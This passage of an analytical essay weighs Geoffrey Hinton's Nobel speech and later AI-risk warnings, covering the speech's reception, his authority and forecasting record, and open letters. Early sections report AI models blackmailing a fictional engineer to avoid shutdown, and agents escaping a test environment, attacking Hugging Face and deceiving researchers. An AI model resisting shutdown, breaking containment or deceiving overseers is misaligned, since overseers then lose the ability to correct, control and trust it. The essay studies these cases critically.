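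Hinton often cites experiments, published by Anthropic in 2025, in which models tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers had built a scenario that left the model few other ways to protect itself. The results show that models can behave this way under pressure, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. The models may also have been partly imitating the many stories about rebellious machines in their training data.

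The events of 2026 are harder to dismiss because they involved real targets. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had instructions to exploit a software flaw. According to Ma, Hinton stressed that they had also worked out how to collaborate and had deceived the researchers to hide what they did. In September, OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards.

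LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the design, but Hinton worries about agents that will use any gap their makers have left to complete a task. He complains that the systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

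The incidents support the claim that agents will override limits, and sometimes deceive people, to reach a goal. They are weak evidence that AI could take control, because no agent in these cases is known to have sought lasting power, and people caught and stopped the agents. However, nobody can count the cases that people missed.

LeCun's point that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity may be the better reassurance for now. But if the risk is low because the models are weak, it will grow as they improve.

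### Will companies put safety first?

In his speech, Hinton mentioned evidence about profit-seeking companies but didn't describe it. He probably had OpenAI mainly in mind. In July 2023, the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. At his news conference in October 2024, Hinton said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits".

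This was decent evidence about one company, though some of it came from people who had lost an argument there. Altman acknowledged at the time that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety. Hinton's claim was also modest, since a company can spend heavily on safety without making it the top priority.

The 2026 incidents strengthen the charge, more so on LeCun's account than on Hinton's. If the escapes were "totally preventable", as LeCun says, then a rich company ran dangerous tests without taking basic precautions. According to Forlini, an OpenAI safety researcher has made a similar complaint about AI labs' understanding of security.

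Some evidence points the other way. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, which meant turning away paying customers. OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have backed Anthropic's call to slow the development of the most advanced models. Ma reports that Hinton considers that better than nothing but not enough. A company that supports a slowdown gives up no revenue until one happens, and each has reason to keep going while its rivals do. Competition may be more of a problem than greed, and governments competing with each other could be just as careless.

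Hinton now proposes a more specific remedy than he did in Stockholm. In an interview on 6 October 2026, summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he called for something like the approval process for new drugs. Developers would have to show that an advanced model was safe before releasing it, and independent experts would check. He thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. Constantin reports that a week later, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

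### AI that cares for people

Rules of this kind might keep an unsafe model off the market, but they don't provide a way to make a superintelligent one safe. In Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton returned to the example of a baby and its mother, proposing that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said (Fortune, 2025). By this point he had largely given up on people staying in charge, and a baby can get its mother to look after it without being in charge.

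Hinton also argued that the instinct would last. Most of these AI mothers, he said, wouldn't want to get rid of it "because they don't want us to die". This resembles his argument about survival. An agent that cares about something has a reason not to remove that care or let anyone else remove it, because without it the agent would do less for the thing it cares about.

Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objected to the dated picture of motherhood and called for governance and accountability instead. In practice, nobody knows how to train such an instinct into a neural network, or how to tell a model that cares from one that has learned to sound caring. LeCun was more sympathetic than might be expected, and described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of a plan LeCun himself had put forward. His plan is to build AI that can only pursue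 the goals people give it, within fixed guardrails that include empathy and submission to humans. But LeCun wants the AI to obey, while Hinton, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), wants something other than an obedient assistant.

Hinton was less sure of the idea by the time he spoke at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026. He still thought it necessary, telling the Telegraph there that "we're toast" unless developers make AI systems "really care about us". But he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive in a system that can rewrite its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

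## How was the speech received, and what authority does a Nobel Prize give?

Few people commented publicly on the speech itself. Reporters summarised it, and an entertainment site covered it seven months later. Most of the praise and criticism on record dates from October 2024, when the Academy announced the prize, or concerns Hinton's warnings in general.

### Coverage of the speech

The next day, the Canadian business publication The Logic ran a short item titled *Smarter-than-human digital beings ‘no longer science fiction,’ Hinton says in Nobel speech*. Hemmadi (2024) wrote that Hinton was using his win as "another platform" for his warnings. The item covered surveillance, weapons and companies that won't put safety first, and mentioned that Hinton had pledged $350,000 of his prize money to Water First, an Ontario charity that helps Indigenous communities get clean drinking water.

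BetaKit's headline mentioned the profit-seeking companies, while The Logic's used the line about science fiction. BetaKit's reporter noted a lengthy ovation, but that was when Hinton went up to receive his prize, hours before his banquet speech. Neither publication quoted anyone else's opinion of the speech.

Matti (2024), writing for the University of Toronto on 16 December, quoted the hopeful sentence about sharing the benefits and summarised the warnings in a clause about "rapid, unfettered progress", although Hinton had said "rapid" but not "unfettered".

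*2024 in Review* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's last newsletter of the year, lists the year's highlights without mentioning the speech, although the institute, a non-profit that advocates AI safety, organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The newsletter went to more than 43,000 subscribers at least a week after the banquet. The institute may have left the speech out because Hinton had told the guests nothing that its readers hadn't already heard from him.

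The newsletter does contain a finding Hinton could have used. The institute had asked a panel of AI experts to grade six companies on safety, and the panel found that the companies couldn't resist cutting corners for profit without independent oversight. Hinton had made much the same charge at the banquet without describing his evidence. The institute campaigns for regulation and chose the panel, but the panelists had at least examined what the companies were doing.

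The speech reached a different audience on 26 July 2025 through the British site LADbible. In *‘Godfather of AI’ shared chilling warning to world after winning Nobel prize*, Jones (2025) quoted much of the first half and wrote that Hinton apparently "regrets it all". But Hinton had said in Stockholm that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. Jones also included the speech's warnings but left out Hinton's appeal to governments, his criticism of companies and his request for research.

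### Approval, and the charge of distraction

Aguirre (2024), in *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*, congratulated Hinton and Hopfield on behalf of the Future of Life Institute on 10 October, two months before the speech. He praised their science and, "just as importantly", their warnings about AI. He also called for accountability and oversight.

Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also approved. His article *Nobel Prizes and AI*, in Communications of the ACM, compared Hinton to the Silicon Valley computer scientists who warned about AI in warfare in the 1980s. Rotenberg treated three of the 2024 awards as a set, in which Hassabis's work pointed to medical breakthroughs, Hinton's advocacy was a reminder of the dangers, and the economist Daron Acemoglu offered a way forward through his research on how institutions decide who gains from new technology. Rotenberg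 thought the Nobel Committee might be making a statement about AI. That reading is doubtful, because the prizes came from three separate committees whose official reasons concern the research.

The award "stunned" Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic. In a column for the Toronto Star, republished on the blog Disconnect, Marx argued that Hinton's claims about superintelligence could distract people from AI's real harms, including its environmental costs and its use against marginalised groups. Marx quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who said in 2023 that people like Hinton "would rather think about this imaginary sci-fi villain" than about their own part in present harms. Marx also cited a CNN interview from May 2023 in which Hinton called such concerns less "existentially serious" than his own, but praised Hinton for the donation to Water First.

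This criticism makes two claims, that Hinton neglects present harms and that his talk of extinction draws other people's attention away from them. The speech partly answers the first, because Hinton spent a third of it on harms that don't require superintelligence and asked governments to deal with them urgently. But of the harms Marx listed, he didn't mention the environment or discrimination, and he touched on workers only by saying "if" the benefits could be shared. He blamed governments, criminals and companies but didn't discuss his own part, which was Bender's complaint.

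The second claim is about how audiences react, so nothing Hinton said at the banquet could settle it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more. The experiments didn't measure legislators' time or research money. Marx could reply that these are limited in a way that worry isn't, but that argument would also need evidence, and the column offers none.

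### Does the prize make him an authority?

Hinton expected the prize to help. In October he had hoped to be "more credible" about what language models understand. By the time he left for Stockholm, he was applying the same idea to the dangers. "It will make people take me more seriously," he said in University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows*. Strangers were asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom. He had also received an invitation to join Nobel Peace Prize laureates in a webinar on whether AI should decide when to launch nuclear weapons. ("I think it's a bad idea," he said.)

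Hinton sometimes overstated what the prize recognised. When BetaKit asked him in October how he reconciled it with his warnings, he replied that the committee had also recognised his safety advocacy, but the official citation mentions only discoveries and inventions.

In the column, Marx makes the simplest case against deferring to Hinton, which is that being excellent at building AI doesn't make someone the right person to ask about its effects on society. This is a good objection to parts of the speech, since Hinton has no special knowledge of political polarization or arms control, and his mistake about phishing statistics is the kind an outsider makes. He is much better qualified to say that nobody writes a neural network's behaviour and that developers can't yet guarantee what goals one will have. His expertise is therefore most relevant to the speech's third paragraph, which his critics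 would most like him to drop, and least relevant to the present harms they want him to discuss.

Even on the question of whether AI will take control, the prize doesn't settle much. The answer depends on what companies, armies and governments do with the technology, as well as on the technology itself. Yann LeCun, who knows the technology as well as Hinton does, thinks the danger is remote.

### Laureates who warned about their own work

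Other Nobel winners had cautioned the public about technology they helped create before Hinton did, according to an October 2024 news story reproduced in WebJosh's *With AI warning, Nobel winner joins ranks of laureates*.

The best-known example is Alexander Fleming, who shared the 1945 prize in Physiology or Medicine for penicillin. He warned in his Nobel lecture that people who took too little of the drug could make their microbes resistant to it. He turned out to be right, but he was also describing an effect that scientists could already produce easily in a laboratory.

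In December 2024, Hinton had nothing comparable to show. A closer precedent is Frédéric Joliot, who shared the 1935 chemistry prize with Irène Joliot-Curie for making new radioactive elements. In his lecture, Joliot predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions years before anybody had produced one. He also worried that such a reaction might spread to all the elements of the planet. The atomic bomb proved his prediction right, but he was wrong about the spread. Like Hinton, he was reasoning from a process he understood to an event nobody had observed.

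Hinton pointed to a different model in his October telephone call with Nobel Prize Outreach. He praised the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. He thought AI would be harder to restrain because it has many more practical uses. Paul Berg, who led the Asilomar effort, didn't win his Nobel Prize until 1980. The biologists had influence because they agreed with each other, which AI researchers do not.

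### Laureates who differ, and a joke about deference

The two men who shared the 2024 physics prize also disagreed on the best-known policy proposal of 2023, the letter calling for a pause, although both were worried about AI. Hopfield signed it, as Aguirre pointed out, and Hinton didn't.

Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction along with Hinton, but he also runs one of the companies competing to develop AI. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body, set up with the US government's help, that would develop benchmarks for AI risks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His disagreement with Hinton is mostly about how much outside force companies need.

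Acemoglu's views are further from Hinton's. In an August 2024 article, *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong*, he argued that the important concern is who controls AI and what they want, not AI's own goals. He also estimated that year that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over a decade, which is hard to reconcile with the assistants Hinton promised the banquet guests. Because Nobel laureates disagree about AI, anyone who wants to defer to one has to decide which.

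In June 2025, Hinton debated Nick Frosst at the University of Toronto. Frosst was one of Hinton's first hires at Google's Toronto laboratory and later co-founded Cohere, which sells language models. He joked that it was "very difficult" to share a stage with a Nobel laureate and contradict him, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Hinton had said that language models are "quite close" to people in consciousness, but Frosst placed them somewhere between a rock and a tree. Frosst accepted that AI safety matters but disputed how large the risks are and what they consist of.

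Frosst has a company to protect, but he also builds these systems, so he could judge Hinton's claims himself. Most politicians and journalists can't, so they can easily rely on the prize instead. It lends the same prestige to everything Hinton says, including his views on machine consciousness, which the physics committee never considered. The prize has also gained him an audience on subjects well outside AI. Scientific American interviewed him in 2026 about the state of American science, and Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, reported his views on the US midterm elections.

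On the night of the banquet, Hinton explained to Swedish television why he was used to being the "only one in the room being right". Most experts had dismissed neural networks for decades, and he had ignored them. That history might be a reason to take him seriously when he is in a minority again, or a reason to suspect that he has come to enjoy being in one. He doesn't rely only on his own instinct, though, since he lowers his estimate of the probability of extinction to allow for colleagues who are less worried.

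### His record as a forecaster

Hinton's best-known forecast failed. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2025, the Mayo Clinic in the United States employed over 50% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

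Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, brought this up in September 2026 when the podcast host Ezra Klein asked him about the odds Hinton gives of catastrophe. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said, as Constantin reports. In the version of the interview carried by the Chinese news site ifeng, Huang said Hinton had predicted that AI would completely replace radiologists and had told medical schools to stop admitting students. Both claims go further than what Hinton said.

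Huang's explanation of why the forecast failed is more useful than his insult. He argued that reading scans is one task in a radiologist's job, whose purpose is to diagnose and care for patients. If software reads scans faster, a hospital can treat more people and may need more radiologists. Hinton drew a conclusion about employment from a forecast about software, which is the kind of inference from technology to society that Marx distrusts.

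But "all" is wrong. Hinton bet his career on neural networks when few others would, and Nvidia's fortune now depends on them. Nor were all his mistakes alarmist. His prediction about radiology was too early, but by his own account he had expected AI in general to take decades longer to reach its present abilities.

Huang's argument about authority was stronger. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said of the 10% figure, according to Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*. Hinton would presumably agree, having told CNN the month before that such estimates were a "wild guess". But Huang himself puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. That figure has no calculation behind it either, and it implies far more certainty than Hinton's. Huang also sells AI chips and would lose sales in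 a slowdown.

Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October with the comparison with a bus, and denied that he was predicting anything specific. If AI takes over, he said, "you don't get a second chance". Constantin also quotes him on rogue agents that communicate with one another. People used to call them science fiction, he said, "and it's all happened".

If the warning isn't a prediction, Hinton doesn't have to defend his record, but he also can't use his successful predictions to support the warning. His radiology forecast also shows that a false alarm can do harm, since hospitals that had followed his advice would now be short of doctors. Huang made a similar point about young people who might skip college because they fear AI will take the jobs. How much harm a false alarm would do depends on what Hinton is asking for. If he turned out to be wrong, more safety research would do fairly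 little harm, while stopping the development of superintelligence would do a great deal.

Hinton's estimate of the risk has become less clear. On 21 October 2026, eight days after the bus remark, Alpañés's headline quoted him as saying there was "a 1% chance it will destroy us". Either he meant a narrower outcome than the one he usually puts at 10% to 20%, or the figures carry very little information. According to Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Hinton told Channel 4 News in November that he now expects an AI disaster like Chernobyl. This prediction may be easier to check because people would survive such a disaster.

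### Open letters since the prize

Hinton signed open letters before he won the Nobel Prize and has continued to sign them since. In April 2025 he joined former OpenAI employees in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the company under the control of its non-profit parent. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The letter may have helped, but the attorneys general were already investigating.

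That October he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The proposed ban went well beyond the pause he had declined to endorse in 2023.

The letter of 13 October 2026, which asked for an international body on containment, was narrower. Its roughly 400 signatories, from 34 countries, also wanted the body to keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public, and wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) that the signatories considered voluntary commitments inadequate, a month after six big technology companies had made some at the White House.

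The press didn't always identify Hinton as a Nobel laureate. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) introduced him as a Nobel Prize winner. Reuters called him an AI pioneer and mentioned his Turing Award, which he shares with Bengio and with LeCun, who didn't sign the call.

It is also hard to find a policy that changed because of the letter or the title. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international board with similar duties in September. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters four days before the letter that the existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. One signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the scientists had acted because models were breaking containment during tests. Those incidents had probably done more than any prize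 to put the subject on governments' agendas.

Two California bills allow a rough comparison of Hinton's influence before and after the prize. Hinton endorsed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it nine days before the Academy announced the physics prize. A year later, the same governor signed SB 53, which required much less of companies. Those weaker requirements are a likelier reason for his signature than Hinton's prize.

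Public opinion about AI barely changed. The Pew Research Center found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024, before the prize, and 50% in June 2025, six months after the speech. The question was about AI in daily life, so the results may not capture a change in how people think about extinction. Concern had risen sharply between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new.
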